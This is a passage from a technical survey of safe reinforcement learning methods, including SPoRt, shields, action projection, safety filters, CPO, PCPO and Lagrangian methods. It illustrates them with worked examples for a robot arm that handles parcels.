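All of these methods use past data to predict how a policy will perform, which works only if the environment stays the same. Chandak and colleagues instead require that a candidate policy be no worse than the current safe one in a future episode. For each past episode, they use importance sampling to estimate what the candidate would have earned. They fit a curve through these estimates and extend it to the future episode. They do the same for the current policy. The candidate replaces the current policy only if the lower confidence limit of its forecast is above the upper limit of the current policy's forecast.

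A forecast needs some regularity in how returns change. Chandak and colleagues prove that a policy's return can jump even when the environment changes slowly. By their formula, if γ is 0.99, rewards are at most 1 and the transition probabilities shift by a total of 0.001 between episodes, the return can change by 9.9, about a tenth of the maximum of 100. They therefore assume directly that every policy's return follows a smooth trend. Gradual wear in a motor fits this assumption, but physical damage, completely new tasks or a sudden switch from one-kilogram to five-kilogram parcels would not.

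The guarantee is also only relative to the current policy. If wear makes the arm crush more parcels under every policy, a candidate still passes as long as its forecast return is no worse than the current policy's, however bad both have become.

### Limiting the ratio of action probabilities

Cloete, Vertovec and Abate (2025), in *SPoRt*, compare policies by their probability of breaking a safety rule, and leave the return out of the guarantee. The experimenters first run a safe base policy many times to find an upper limit p_b on the probability that an episode breaks the rule. The new policy must then satisfy

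π(a|s) ≤ α π_b(a|s)

for every action and state. If an episode has at most T steps, its probability of breaking the rule is at most αᵀ p_b.

The probability of a trajectory is the product of the environment's probabilities, which are the same for both policies, and the policy's action probabilities. Each of the T policy factors is at most α times as large under the new policy as under the present one, so the trajectory is at most αᵀ times as likely. Summing over all unsafe trajectories gives the bound, which requires no model of the environment and holds before the new policy has run.

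Cloete and colleagues enforce the ratio by projection, replacing the new policy's action distribution at each step with the nearest permitted one. For policies that sample actions from Gaussian distributions, finding that replacement is a small convex problem that a desktop computer solves in milliseconds. During training, only the projected policy acts, and the learner updates its network based on the results.

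In one experiment, a simulated vehicle had to reach a goal within 21 steps without hitting a hazard. About 10,000 runs of the base policy gave an upper bound of 0.009 on its probability of failure. With α = 1.12, the guaranteed bound rose to 0.1, while the average time to the goal fell only from 14.0 to 13.7 steps. At about α = 1.25, the bound reached 1 and no longer guaranteed anything. The true risk was much lower, with tests of 1,000 episodes giving an upper bound of about 0.025 over this whole range. For the policy trained with projection, the bound from testing stayed at about 0.025 even at α = 100. A policy trained beforehand without regard for the hazard did much worse at α = 100, where its average path crossed the hazard.

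Long episodes make the bound useless. With 100 steps, α = 1.05 would push the bound above 1. Cloete and colleagues reduced the vehicle's control frequency tenfold to keep T low, but slower control may itself be dangerous on a real machine. Anisimov and colleagues add that the method covers adaptation to a single task and does not protect safety on earlier tasks. The theorem allows the environment to change if the ratio also limits how much more likely each next state becomes. But heavier parcels may take the arm to states it almost never reached with light ones, and then no useful α exists.

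### What a floor on return leaves out

A floor on return protects people and parcels only if harm lowers the return by enough to outweigh any gains. Suppose the baseline delivers 90 parcels a day and crushes 1, while a new policy delivers 97 and crushes 5. If the return is one point per delivery with no penalty for crushing, the new policy passes any test against the baseline. With a penalty of w points per crushed parcel, the scores are 90 − w and 97 − 5w, so the new policy fails only if w is more than 1.75.

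A floor on reward can even protect unsafe behaviour. Coursey and colleagues' cheetah lost over 40% of its reward once it was penalised for speeding. A rule that no update may lose more than 10% would therefore have kept the speeding policy instead of the slower, safer one.

The quality of the baseline also matters, because every method here accepts a new policy that is exactly as dangerous as the old one. SPIBB even preserves the baseline's behaviour wherever data are scarce, as they are for emergencies. If the baseline brakes too late on the rare occasions when someone reaches across the belt, the new policy will too, at least until the recordings contain enough examples of other responses. Staying close to a poor baseline also reduces performance. On random problems with a bad baseline and little data, Laroche and colleagues found that ordinary learning performed better on average than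 SPIBB and was among the safest methods.

Engineers can avoid the problem of weights by combining the floor with the cost limit of a constrained Markov decision process:

J(π) ≥ J(π_b) − ε and J_C(π) ≤ d.

The floor then keeps the policy useful, and the ceiling on cost keeps it safe regardless of how the baseline behaved. Trust-region methods with cost limits put a similar ceiling on each update. *Multi-Objective SPIBB* (Satija, Thomas and colleagues, 2021) combines baseline bootstrapping with safety constraints for finite problems. The floor and the ceiling may conflict, as they would for the cheetah, and the engineers then have to give up some return.

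Checking a ceiling on rare harm also requires more data. By Hoeffding's inequality, estimating the share of episodes with a crushed parcel to within 0.001 at 95% confidence takes 1.5 million episodes. If no parcel breaks in any test, the simpler rule that Cloete and colleagues use for their base policy requires far fewer. A policy that fails in at least one episode in 1,000 has less than a 5% chance of completing 3,000 episodes without a failure, so 3,000 clean episodes are enough to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000.

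### Fixed and moving baselines

A continual learner also has to decide which policy counts as "present". If every update may lose 1% of the previous policy's return, the losses compound, and after 100 updates the policy may retain only

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

of the original return, even though every single update passed its test. With a fixed baseline, the hundredth policy must still earn at least 99%. The same arithmetic applies to cost. A rule that lets each update raise the cost by 1% permits 2.7 times the original cost after 100 updates, whereas a ceiling at d stays at d.

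Ratio limits compound even faster. Suppose engineers run SPoRt with α = 1.02 and 21 steps, and use each new policy as the base for the next without measuring how often it fails. One update raises the limit on the probability of failure from 0.009 to about 0.014. After ten updates the limit is 0.58, and after twelve it is above 1. Measuring the new policies would reset the calculation, but each measurement requires thousands of episodes.

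Setting the tolerance to zero permits no loss but slows learning. With 600 episodes and a margin of 0.05, a candidate whose true return is 0.05 above the baseline then passes the test only about half the time, and one that matches the baseline passes at most 5% of the time. With a tolerance of 0.05, about half of the candidates that match the baseline pass. Chandak and colleagues use a moving baseline with zero tolerance, so losses can accumulate only when the test passes a worse policy by mistake.

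A fixed baseline has a different weakness, which is that it doesn't protect later gains. If learning has raised the return from 0.4 to 0.8, a floor just below 0.4 allows the next update to lose almost the entire gain. Thomas and colleagues suggest that users might raise the floor to the estimated performance of the best policy so far, although they keep it fixed in their experiments. A floor that can rise but never fall prevents both the slow decline and the sudden loss.

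A floor based on the baseline's return works less well when the task changes. If heavier parcels reduce the best achievable return to 0.6, a floor of 0.8 rejects every candidate, and the arm keeps gains tuned for light parcels. The engineers would have to re-estimate the baseline's return under the new load. Recordings made a hundred updates later may not help much, because the later policies act very differently from the baseline, which makes the importance weights extreme. Otherwise, they must run the old baseline again with heavy parcels, which it may crush.

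## Why do neural networks break the guarantees, and can the constraint be moved elsewhere?

With a floor on return, engineers don't have to describe the safe region, but they give up projection. Projection also has a problem when the policy is a neural network, because its guarantees depend on the safe region being convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. The parcel arm's region θ1 + θ2 ≤ 2 is convex, but a network's safe region usually is not.

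Convexity makes the nearest safe point unique because, if two were equally near, the point halfway between them would be nearer still and also safe. Averages of safe parameters are safe too, so a learner can smooth out noise by averaging its last hundred parameter vectors without a new safety check. Regret proofs often use a further property, which is that projecting a proposal y onto a convex region never takes it farther from any point u inside the region:

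‖proj(y) − u‖ ≤ ‖y − u‖.

When the safe region is convex, projection never undoes the gradient steps' progress toward the best safe u, so a proof can track the learner's distance from that u. Bou Ammar and colleagues' √R theorem also assumes a convex region.

### Two weights are enough

A network that multiplies its input x by w1 and then by w2 outputs w1·w2·x. Suppose this output is a torque, and the policy is safe as long as |w1·w2| ≤ 1. The weights (4, 0.25) and (0.25, 4) are both safe and give the same policy, since both products are 1. But their midpoint, (2.125, 2.125), has a product of about 4.5, more than four times the limit.

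The other benefits of convexity also disappear. The proposal (3, 3) has two nearest safe points, roughly (2.62, 0.38) and (0.38, 2.62), each at a distance of 2.65. If the learner projects to (2.62, 0.38), its distance from (0.38, 2.62) grows from 2.65 to 3.16. A regret proof that compares the learner with (0.38, 2.62) therefore can't rely on projection never increasing the distance between them.

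Bou Ammar and colleagues held either the basis or the coefficients fixed while adjusting the other, but this approach works less well for a larger network. If all the other layers are frozen, the output is linear in the last layer's weights, so a cap on the torque in a given state is convex in those weights. However, the earlier layers act through non-linear functions, and freezing them would stop the network from learning new features.

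Larger networks also contain many copies of the same policy. A hidden layer of 64 units has 64! possible orders, about 10⁸⁹, and they all give the same policy if each unit keeps its own weights. Averaging two copies can destroy the behaviour they share. Suppose an arm should brake with a torque equal to its speed x, and its network computes

max(0, x) − max(0, −x) = x

with two hidden units. One unit has an incoming and an outgoing weight of 1, and the other has an incoming and an outgoing weight of −1. If an engineer swaps the units and averages the result with the original network, every weight becomes 0 and the arm doesn't brake at all.

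The safe region can also consist of separate pieces. If the two-weight network has to brake with at least half the permitted strength, the condition becomes 0.5 ≤ w1·w2 ≤ 1. The weights are then either both positive or both negative, and every path between the two pieces crosses w1·w2 = 0, which violates the condition. Here both pieces contain the same policies, so a learner confined to one can still reach every safe policy. In larger networks, separate pieces may contain different policies. A learner that takes small steps and must be safe after each one can then miss the best policy, just as SafeOpt never reached the gain of 9 from its seed at 1.

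In the two-weight network with the original limit, the non-convexity comes from expressing the constraint in terms of the weights. The network's behavior depends only on the product m = w1·w2, whose safe values form the convex interval from −1 to 1. Engineers can keep the constraint on the weights by working inside a box, which is convex even when the region around it is not, or move the constraint to another space.

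### Counting visits

For problems with finitely many states and actions, such a space exists. Instead of weights or action probabilities, it uses the frequency with which a policy visits each state and takes each action there:

ρ(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a).

The factor 1 − γ makes the frequencies add up to 1. Expected cost is linear in them:

J_C(π) = 1/(1 − γ) × Σ ρ(s, a) c(s, a),

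where c(s, a) is the cost of action a in state s. The frequencies that a policy can produce are those that are non-negative and satisfy, for every state s,

Σₐ ρ(s, a) = (1 − γ) p₀(s) + γ Σ P(s|s′, a′) ρ(s′, a′).

Here p₀ gives the probabilities of the starting states, P gives the transition probabilities, and the last sum runs over all preceding states s′ and actions a′. The equation means that visits to a state equal starts there plus arrivals from preceding states. These conditions are linear, so they define a convex set. A limit on expected cost is also linear, so the safe part of the set is convex too.

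The change of space helps even when the policy is a simple table. Suppose the parcel arm starts fast with probability p and, after a fast start, keeps pushing near the belt with probability q. It crushes a parcel only if it does both, so the probability of an accident is pq. With a limit of 0.2, the policies (1, 0.2) and (0.2, 1) are both safe, but their average, (0.6, 0.6), has an accident probability of 0.36. If we average their visits instead, the arm starts fast in 60% of runs and keeps pushing in 20%, so q is 0.2/0.6, or one third. The resulting policy, (0.6, 1/3), has an accident probability of 0.2, which is exactly the limit.

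Tossing a coin at the start of each run to decide which of the two policies the arm follows produces the same averages. *Double Duality* (2024) uses this fact in a short proof of convexity. If an agent draws a policy at random and follows it throughout the run, its expected visit frequencies are the average of the individual policies' frequencies.

Working directly with visit frequencies is rarely practical for a robot. With 100 angles, 100 speeds and 10 torques, the arm would have 100,000 frequencies. The learner would also need to know the transition probabilities, which change when the parcels get heavier. And the set of frequencies that a particular network can produce may not be convex, even though the set for all policies is. Researchers therefore use visit frequencies mainly to prove results about other methods.

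### Finding the right price for cost

One such method puts a price λ ≥ 0 on exceeding the cost limit and maximises

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ[J_C(π) − d].

For a policy within the limit, the bracket is zero or negative, so L is at least as large as the return. The maximum of L over all policies is therefore an upper bound on the best safe policy's return for any nonnegative Lagrange multiplier. The duality gap is the difference between the lowest of these upper bounds and the best safe return.

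Suppose a slow policy has a return of 4 and an expected cost of 0, a fast one has a return of 10 and an expected cost of 1, and the cost limit is 0.25. With a Lagrange multiplier λ on the constraint, the slow policy scores 4 + 0.25λ and the fast one scores 10 − 0.75λ. The higher of the two scores is lowest at λ = 6, where both equal 5.5. If the arm may randomise, it can use the fast policy a quarter of the time, which gives an expected return of 5.5 at an expected cost of 0.25, so the duality gap is zero. If it must always use the same policy, the best safe return is 4 and the gap is 1.5.

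*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves that the duality gap is zero whenever rewards and costs are bounded and at least one policy stays strictly within every limit. Given the best policies for any two settings of the limits, some policy has the average of their visit frequencies, so it meets the average limits and earns the average return. The best return is therefore a concave function of the limits, and a standard theorem then implies a zero gap.

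*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) observes that, by this result, constrained learning seems no harder than ordinary reinforcement learning, apart from finding λ. In the example, however, the slow policy, the fast policy and every mixture of them score 5.5 at λ = 6, so a learner that maximises L may well return the fast one, which has four times the permitted cost. The fast policy scores highest at λ = 5.9 and the slow one at λ = 6.1, so a learner that adjusts λ as it learns can swing between unsafe and overcautious behaviour.

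### The error a network adds

A network cannot represent every policy exactly. Paternain and colleagues call a parameterisation ε-universal if, for every policy, some setting of θ brings its action probabilities to within a total difference of ε in every state. With B as the largest possible size of any reward or cost at a single step, the dual value for such a network falls below the best safe return by at most

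B(1 + Λ) ε / (1 − γ),

where Λ is the sum of the optimal prices for slightly stricter limits. With B = 1, Λ = 6, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 7, on a scale where returns cannot exceed 100. It grows when a small tightening of the limits would cost a lot of return, because the prices are then high.

Paternain and colleagues illustrated the theorem on a grid where an agent could reach its goal by a short, unsafe bridge or a longer, safe one. They required it to avoid the unsafe bridge with 99% probability, and it learned to take the safe one. When they merged neighbouring states so that the policy couldn't distinguish them, the gap widened. With the coarsest merging, the agent found no successful policy.

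They also acknowledge that the networks in common use are generally not ε-universal, because they output only the mean, and sometimes the variance, of a distribution. A vehicle facing an obstacle might do best to swerve left half the time and right half the time. A bell curve can't represent that choice, and one centred between the two directions makes driving into the obstacle the most likely action. The convergence theorem also assumes that the learner gets close to the maximum of L for every setting of the Lagrange multipliers, but for a network that maximisation is a non-convex problem.

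The zero gap also depends on the environment having a single set of transition probabilities. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example in which a transition probability can lie anywhere in a range and the policy must meet its limit in the worst case. The gap in this example is positive and disappears when the range shrinks to a single value. Different policies can have different worst-case transition probabilities, so the worst-case cost is no longer linear in one set of visit frequencies. A robot that must stay safe across an unknown range of parcel weights faces this kind of problem.

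### What recent theorems cover

Much theory for learners that adjust the price avoids the swinging by making its guarantee about a random mixture of all the policies the learner has passed through. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, prove guarantees for the final policy instead. They add a bonus for entropy, which rewards the policy for keeping its choices random, so that each price has exactly one best policy. With a bonus of weight 1, the arm in the example runs fast with probability

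1/(1 + e^(λ−6)),

which changes smoothly with the price and equals 0.25 at λ ≈ 7.1. In their own test with two possible actions, a standard method kept oscillating, while a version of theirs converged to the best return with no violation.

For policies stored as tables, a policy-gradient method provably brings the final policy within ε of the best return, with no limit violated by more than ε, using a number of gradient evaluations that grows as 1/ε^3.5, up to logarithmic factors. A tenfold gain in accuracy thus takes about 3,000 times as many evaluations. Unlike most earlier results of this kind, this one doesn't require the agent to have some chance of starting in every state. The rate also holds for log-linear policies, which score each action by a weighted sum of features, but only if the error due to the features is of order ε⁴ or less.

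Results for broader classes of policies require stronger conditions. Lu and colleagues list rates of 1/ε⁴ for a single limit and 1/ε⁶ for several, both of which assume that the Fisher information matrix never becomes degenerate, meaning that every small change in the parameters changes the policy. The two-weight network violates this assumption because its policy stays the same as the weights move along the curve w1·w2 = 1. Networks with rectified linear units, a common type, also keep the same policy when one layer is scaled up and the next is scaled down to match, so these theorems, as stated, do not apply to them.

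*Global Convergence for Average Reward Constrained MDPs with Primal-Dual Actor Critic Algorithm* (Xu, Ganesh and colleagues, 2025) covers agents that run indefinitely and maximise average reward, with general policy parameterisations. Over T steps, the shortfall in reward and the constraint violation shrink as 1/√T, up to logarithmic factors, if the learner knows the mixing time, which is roughly how long the system takes to forget its starting state. Without that knowledge, the rate becomes 1/T^(0.5−ε), and T must be at least of the order of the mixing time to the power 2/ε. For a mixing time of 10 steps and ε = 0.1, that is 10²⁰ steps. Neither paper guarantees that every policy used during learning will stay within its limits, so a robot that learns while operating needs further protection.

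### Randomising between whole policies

The coin toss used to prove that the set of visit frequencies is convex can also be used for learning. *Reinforcement Learning with Convex Constraints* (Miryoosefi, Brantley and colleagues, 2019) uses mixed policies, in which the agent draws one policy at random at the start of each episode and follows it to the end. *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints* (2019) makes its set of policies convex in the same way. The shape of the weight space doesn't matter because the agent averages over choices of policy, not over the networks' weights.

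Miryoosefi and colleagues describe each policy by a vector of expected totals, such as distance travelled and collisions, and look for a mixture of policies whose average vector lies in a convex target set. This allows constraints that an ordinary cost limit cannot express. In one grid world, for example, the agent had to keep its path short, rarely hit a rock, and visit the squares about equally often.

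The APPROPO algorithm sets up a game between two players. The first chooses a direction λ that measures how far the policies miss the target. The second corrects the miss by using an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm to find a policy that maximizes the total of the reward −λ·z. Gradient descent then updates λ, and the process repeats for T rounds. The final mixture draws each of the T policies with equal probability.

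If a suitable mixture exists and the length of z never exceeds 1, the basic version of the theorem guarantees that after T rounds the final mixture is within 2/√T of the target set, plus any error from imperfect learning or measurement. Getting within 0.1 takes up to 400 rounds, each requiring its own reinforcement learning run. With neural networks, a run isn't guaranteed to find a nearly optimal policy, so non-convexity in the weights remains a problem within each round.

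The safety guarantee is also weak because it holds only on average over the random draw of policies. If the parcel arm mixes the slow and fast policies three to one, it meets its limit of 0.25 on average but reaches four times that limit in every episode that uses the fast policy. Lu and colleagues call this undesirable for safety-critical applications, and they also object to storing every intermediate policy.

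Engineers could avoid the unsafe episodes by mixing only policies that are safe on their own. But a mixture's return is the average of its policies' returns, so the arm would do at least as well by always running the best of them. Mixing can therefore improve on the best safe policy's return only if at least one policy in the mixture breaks a limit.

### Returning to a policy that software can verify

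A different approach trains a network freely and then looks for a simpler policy nearby that software can prove safe. In *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration* (2020), the agent combines a network f with a simple policy g, called a shield. The proof that g is safe comes with a set of states φ that the agent never leaves while it follows g. The combined policy is

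h(s) = f(s) if every state that could follow lies in φ, and g(s) otherwise.

Safety then follows by induction. If the agent starts in φ, each next state is also in φ, because the check ensures this when the network acts and the proof about g ensures it when the shield acts. This holds for any weights in f, so the network can keep learning without a new proof.

For the parcel arm, g could be the two-gain controller, and φ could contain the states from which that controller can still stop the arm above the belt. When the network outputs a hard push, a worst-case model predicts the speeds and positions that might result. If any of these lies outside φ, the two-gain controller acts instead.

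The shield also improves during learning. The algorithm is a form of mirror descent, like the one behind Bou Ammar and colleagues' projection, but it works on policies rather than parameter vectors. Gradient steps improve the policy in the larger class that includes networks, and a projection brings the result back to the class of verifiable shields. The network class can also represent each shield, so learning can continue from the projected shield. Unlike a fixed shield, one that improves may come to control a larger set φ, which gives the network more room.

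Reordering a network's hidden units does not affect a projection between policies. But the class of verifiable policies need not be convex either, and the gradients are only approximate. Verification works best on compact symbolic rules, so a shield can reproduce only part of what a network has learned. The proof also depends on the worst-case model. If that model covers parcels only up to two kilograms, a five-kilogram parcel may move the arm outside φ even though every check passes.

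### Correcting each action

The constraint can also act directly on the command that the network sends to the motors. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set* (Gros, Zanon and Bemporad, 2020) replaces each proposed action with the nearest one in a safe set S(x), which depends on the state x. An action belongs to this set only if the agent can also stay safe at every later step. Computing this set exactly can be prohibitively difficult. The paper also describes an implicit version, in which a predictive controller accepts an action only if, for some continuation, every trajectory that disturbances might cause stays within the limits.

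The set of safe actions is usually far smaller than the space of weights, but it may not be convex either. If there is an obstacle ahead, swerving left and swerving right may both be safe while driving straight is not, so a proposal to drive straight has two nearest safe actions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant et al., 2025) assumes a convex set and notes that engineers commonly construct convex approximations inside the true one. In this example, the approximation might exclude the option of swerving left.

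Projection makes each action safe, but the result may not be the best safe action. Suppose the arm has two motors whose torques u1 and u2 must not add up to more than 2, and the long-run loss from an action has the same form as the weighted distance between gains in the first projection example:

Q(u) = (3 − u1)² + 4(1 − u2)².

A learner that ignores the limit proposes (3, 1), where the loss is 0. The nearest safe action, (2, 0), has a loss of 5, while the best safe action, (1.4, 0.6), has a loss of 3.2. For Q-learning, which learns a function Q and picks the action with the lowest value, Gros and colleagues recommend minimising Q directly over the safe set. They also point out that a learner that takes only safe actions has no data on unsafe ones, so Q may have its minimum outside the safe set simply because its estimates there are wrong.

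Policy-gradient methods need a correction to the gradient. At (2, 0), the direction that lowers the loss fastest is (2, 8). This is the sum of (5, 5), which points straight out of the safe set, and (−3, 3), which runs along its boundary. Only the part along the boundary can change the action the motors carry out, so for a deterministic policy the correction removes the outward part. Without the correction, the learner keeps pushing the proposal outwards. Since a network uses the same weights in all states, this push also changes its actions in other states, which may make the learned policy suboptimal.

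Gros and colleagues prove that, for policies that sample their actions, the gradient is unbiased if the learner combines the probability of the proposed action with the advantage of the executed action.

### What the filter hides

Even a correctly trained policy can keep proposing unsafe actions that the projection has to correct. In the example, the corrected gradient moves the proposal from (3, 1) to (2.4, 1.6). Learning then stops, because the projection turns this proposal into the best safe action, (1.4, 0.6). The proposed torques still add up to 4, twice the limit, and training does not reduce that total.

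Markgraf and colleagues call the cause action aliasing. The proposals (2.5, 0.5), (3, 1) and (12, 10) are all projected to (2, 0), so they earn the same reward and the learner can't distinguish a slightly unsafe action from a very unsafe one. In one of their simulated quadrotor examples, the proposals settled outside the safe set, and the projected action was not the best safe one.

This supports Anisimov and colleagues' objection that a filter can hide forgetting until the filter fails. Suppose the filter independently stops 99% of unsafe proposals. If the policy makes such proposals in 1% of steps, an unsafe action gets through once in 10,000 steps. If the policy forgets and makes them in half of all steps, one gets through every 200 steps. The network also isn't safe to move to a machine that lacks the filter.

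One can argue that the network does not need to be safe by itself, because a safety filter can correct its actions. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) prove a theorem that supports this view in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*. They define a perfect filter as one that leaves an action unchanged if the agent can still avoid failure forever afterwards, and otherwise replaces it with an action for which this is true. If the agent starts in a state from which safety is possible, such a filter keeps it safe under whatever sequence of policies a learning algorithm produces. A policy that is optimal when it acts through the filter also performs as well as the best policy that never fails.

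Gros and colleagues' warning concerns learners that ignore the projection. Oh and colleagues keep the filter in place during training and treat it as part of the environment, so their result doesn't contradict that warning. In the two-motor example, proposing (3, 1) then gives the learner a loss of 5 and proposing (2.4, 1.6) a loss of 3.2, so it can learn to prefer the second without being given any information about the filter. Their theorem also doesn't require the set of safe actions to be convex, because the filter may replace an unsafe action with any safe one, not just the nearest.

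They tested the idea on a simulated car in two tasks, reaching a goal among pillars and driving quickly around a circle inside a walled square. One filter simulated each proposed action followed by an emergency manoeuvre, and allowed the action only if the car could still reach a known safe state, such as standing still. With this filter, the car had no violations in five training runs per task, and its final return matched or exceeded that of learners without a filter. Another filter, which relied on a neural network's estimate of whether a state was safe, allowed some violations, but fewer than constrained policy optimisation or an ordinary learner whose episodes ended at each violation.

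Perfect filters are hard to build. Oh and colleagues note that computing one exactly is impractical beyond about six continuous state variables, and their benchmark has more than 40 observed variables. If engineers use a neural network as the filter, the whole system's safety depends on that network's accuracy. The filter that avoided all violations needed both a simulator and a state in which the car was certain to be safe. An arm holding a heavy parcel may have no such state, because it can sag or drop the parcel when it stops.

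The theorem also assumes that the transition probabilities never change. One filter can work for any number of new destinations, but not for a new parcel weight. With heavier parcels the arm needs more distance to brake, so a filter built for light ones will approve speeds from which the arm can no longer stop in time. A policy that still behaves safely without the filter may rarely come near those speeds, while one that relies on the filter may reach them often. The reply to Anisimov and colleagues is convincing for a fixed machine with an accurate filter, but their objection still holds in continual learning, where the machine or its load may change.

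Engineers can at least make the forgetting visible by recording how often the filter intervenes and how far it moves each action. They can also train against it. A common remedy subtracts a penalty

w‖u − u_safe‖²

from the reward, where u is the proposed action and u_safe the one that the filter lets through. The learner can then distinguish (2.5, 0.5) from (12, 10), and has a reason to move its proposals back towards the safe set. Markgraf and colleagues found that penalties of this kind often improved the return as well. But large values of w could reduce it considerably on a pendulum, and with one of the two learning algorithms the penalty slightly worsened performance on a navigation task, where the best route ran close to the obstacles. A strong reward can outweigh this penalty just as it can outweigh elastic weight consolidation, but the filter still checks every action, so the policy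 becomes more dependent on the filter without immediately causing an accident.

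## How can updates be kept safe when the region must be estimated?

An action filter can prevent accidents even as the network behind it loses its safe behavior. To keep the network itself safe, a learner can estimate the region of safe weights from experience when it has no explicit description of that region. The estimate only has to be accurate near the current weights, because the learner estimates again after each small update. A local estimate can also be convex even if the true region is not, which makes the nearest safe point easy to compute.

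### Constrained policy optimisation

CPO, the algorithm of Achiam and colleagues, applies the performance difference lemma to cost. Since the learner has data only from its current policy πₖ, CPO treats the visited states as unchanged and requires

J_C(πₖ) + 1/(1 − γ) × E[A_C(s, a)] ≤ d.

The states come from πₖ and the actions from the new policy. A_C is the advantage measured in cost instead of return. CPO also limits the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two policies to δ so that they visit similar states. This divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ, and is zero when they are identical.

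For a network with thousands of weights, even this problem is too expensive, so CPO approximates it near the current weights θₖ. Writing x for the change in weights, it maximises gᵀx subject to

c + bᵀx ≤ 0 and ½xᵀHx ≤ δ.

Here g and b are the gradients of reward and cost, c = J_C(πₖ) − d is negative when the current policy is within its limit, and H is the Fisher information matrix. The first condition restricts the step to one side of a plane and the second restricts it to an ellipsoid, so the permitted steps form a convex set whatever the shape of the true region. The algorithm then uses its data to estimate the solution's cost and divergence, and shortens the step if either is too high.

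The parcel arm starts at gains of (1, 0.6), and their sum can rise by 0.4 before it reaches the force limit. Let H be diagonal with entries 1 and 4, the reward gradient be (2, 1), and δ be 0.5, which is unrealistically large but keeps the arithmetic simple. CPO takes the step (0.74, −0.34) to (1.74, 0.26), which is exactly on the force limit.

Errors may still carry the arm outside the safe region. If the gains added up to 3.6, no permitted step could bring their sum back to 2, because a step within the ellipsoid can reduce it by at most 1.12. In such cases CPO ignores the reward and takes a recovery step, which lowers the estimated cost as far as δ permits. For the arm, this step is (−0.89, −0.22).

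The linear approximation is one source of error. Suppose the two-weight network must satisfy w1·w2 ≥ 0.5 and its weights are (1, 0.5). The approximation permits raising w1 by 0.1 and lowering w2 by 0.05, but the product is then 0.495. A step one tenth as long gives 0.49995, which is an error one hundredth as large, because the error shrinks with the square of the step length.

### A bound above the highest possible cost

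Even if CPO could solve its problem exactly, the visited states would change a little. Achiam and colleagues prove that the new policy's expected cost is at most

d + √(2δ)·γε/(1 − γ)²,

where ε is the largest absolute value, in any state, of the new policy's average cost advantage. With δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, the excess over d is

0.141 × 0.99 × 0.1 / 0.0001 ≈ 140.

If the cost per step is at most 1, the total discounted cost of any policy is at most 100, so the bound rules out no policy. Achiam and colleagues used γ = 0.995 in their experiments, which raises the excess to about 560, compared with their cost limits of 0.1 to 10. If ε stayed the same, δ would have to be about 20,000 times smaller to reduce the excess in the first example to 1.

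The bound becomes loose at the step in the proof that limits the total difference between the old and new frequencies of visiting each state to 2γ/(1 − γ) times the average difference in action probabilities. In the example this limit is 14, although two sets of frequencies can never differ by more than 2. Using 2 instead would still leave an excess of 20.

In practice, CPO did much better than its proof guarantees. Achiam and colleagues trained a point mass, a four-legged robot and a humanoid to run in a circle without leaving a safe strip. They also trained the point mass and the four-legged robot to collect apples while avoiding bombs. CPO kept the cost close to its limit in every task. A small change in torque seldom changes which states the policy visits by as much as the proof allows for, and CPO measures the cost again after every update, so it can correct an error before it grows.

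Most of these experiments also had a built-in margin. The team trained a model to predict how likely the robot was to enter an unsafe state soon, and added that prediction to the cost. This almost completely offset CPO's approximation errors. Without it, CPO was still nearly within its limits.

CPO's final check relies on a sample, so passing it doesn't prove that the policy meets its limit in the environment. For the four-legged robot's circle task, each batch contained about 200 episodes of 500 steps. With a cost of 0 or 1 per step, Hoeffding's inequality gives a one-sided 95% confidence margin of about 16 for the expected discounted cost, while the limit was only 10. The true error is probably smaller, because Hoeffding's inequality allows for the worst possible spread.

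### Improving first and projecting second

*Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* (Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2020) handles reward and safety in separate steps. Its algorithm, PCPO, first takes the best step for reward within the KL limit, ignoring cost. It then projects the result onto the linear estimate of the safe region.

The reward step moves the arm's gains from (1, 0.6) to (1.97, 0.72). Projection brings them back to (1.42, 0.58) if distance is measured with the Fisher matrix, and to (1.62, 0.38) if it is Euclidean. CPO's step has a higher predicted reward than either, because CPO searches for the best step that meets both conditions.

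PCPO has the advantage when the policy starts outside the region. If the gains add up to 3.6, its projection reaches the estimated limit in a single update, and the reward still influences where it lands. That update may exceed the KL limit, though. From a safe policy, PCPO has the same worst-case bound as CPO, but from an unsafe one the theorem replaces δ by

δ + c²/(2bᵀH⁻¹b),

which for the arm is 1.52 instead of 0.5. The guarantee therefore weakens as the starting violation grows.

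On four simulated tasks, including traffic control, PCPO had on average 3.5 times fewer violations and about 15% more reward than earlier methods. On the two point-mass tasks, it had 66 and 15 times fewer violations than CPO for the same reward. These comparisons left out the predicted-danger term that had helped CPO in the original experiments.

PCPO with the Fisher distance also failed in a task with traffic lights on a road grid, where it violated the limit more than an algorithm that ignored the limit. Computing H⁻¹b exactly requires too much computation for a network, so PCPO approximates it in ten iterations, and on this task the approximation was inaccurate. With 20 iterations, the violations decreased. The Euclidean version, which doesn't need H⁻¹b, generally stayed within the limits better, but its reward fluctuated more.

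### Charging for violations

Lagrangian methods, such as PPO-Lag in Coursey and colleagues' comparison, skip the projection and put the price λ on cost instead. They adjust it after each batch:

λ ← max(0, λ + α[J_C(π) − d]).

The penalty weight λ rises while the constraint cost is above its limit and falls while it is below, so the policy has to violate the limit before λ increases. Achiam and colleagues set the learning rate α to 0.01, so a cost 10 above its limit raises λ by 0.1 per update. If the policy becomes safe only when λ reaches 6, the learner needs 60 updates at that rate, or six million time steps at the batch size they used for the four-legged robot.

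Their Lagrangian learner showed this delay on the circle task. The four-legged robot roughly respected its limit until it learned to run at about iteration 350, and then its constraint cost rose sharply. Starting with a penalty weight of 1,000 kept the point mass safe but could greatly reduce its reward. A fixed weight was no easier to set. At 1, the four-legged robot accumulated very high constraint costs, and at 5 it never learned to earn any reward.

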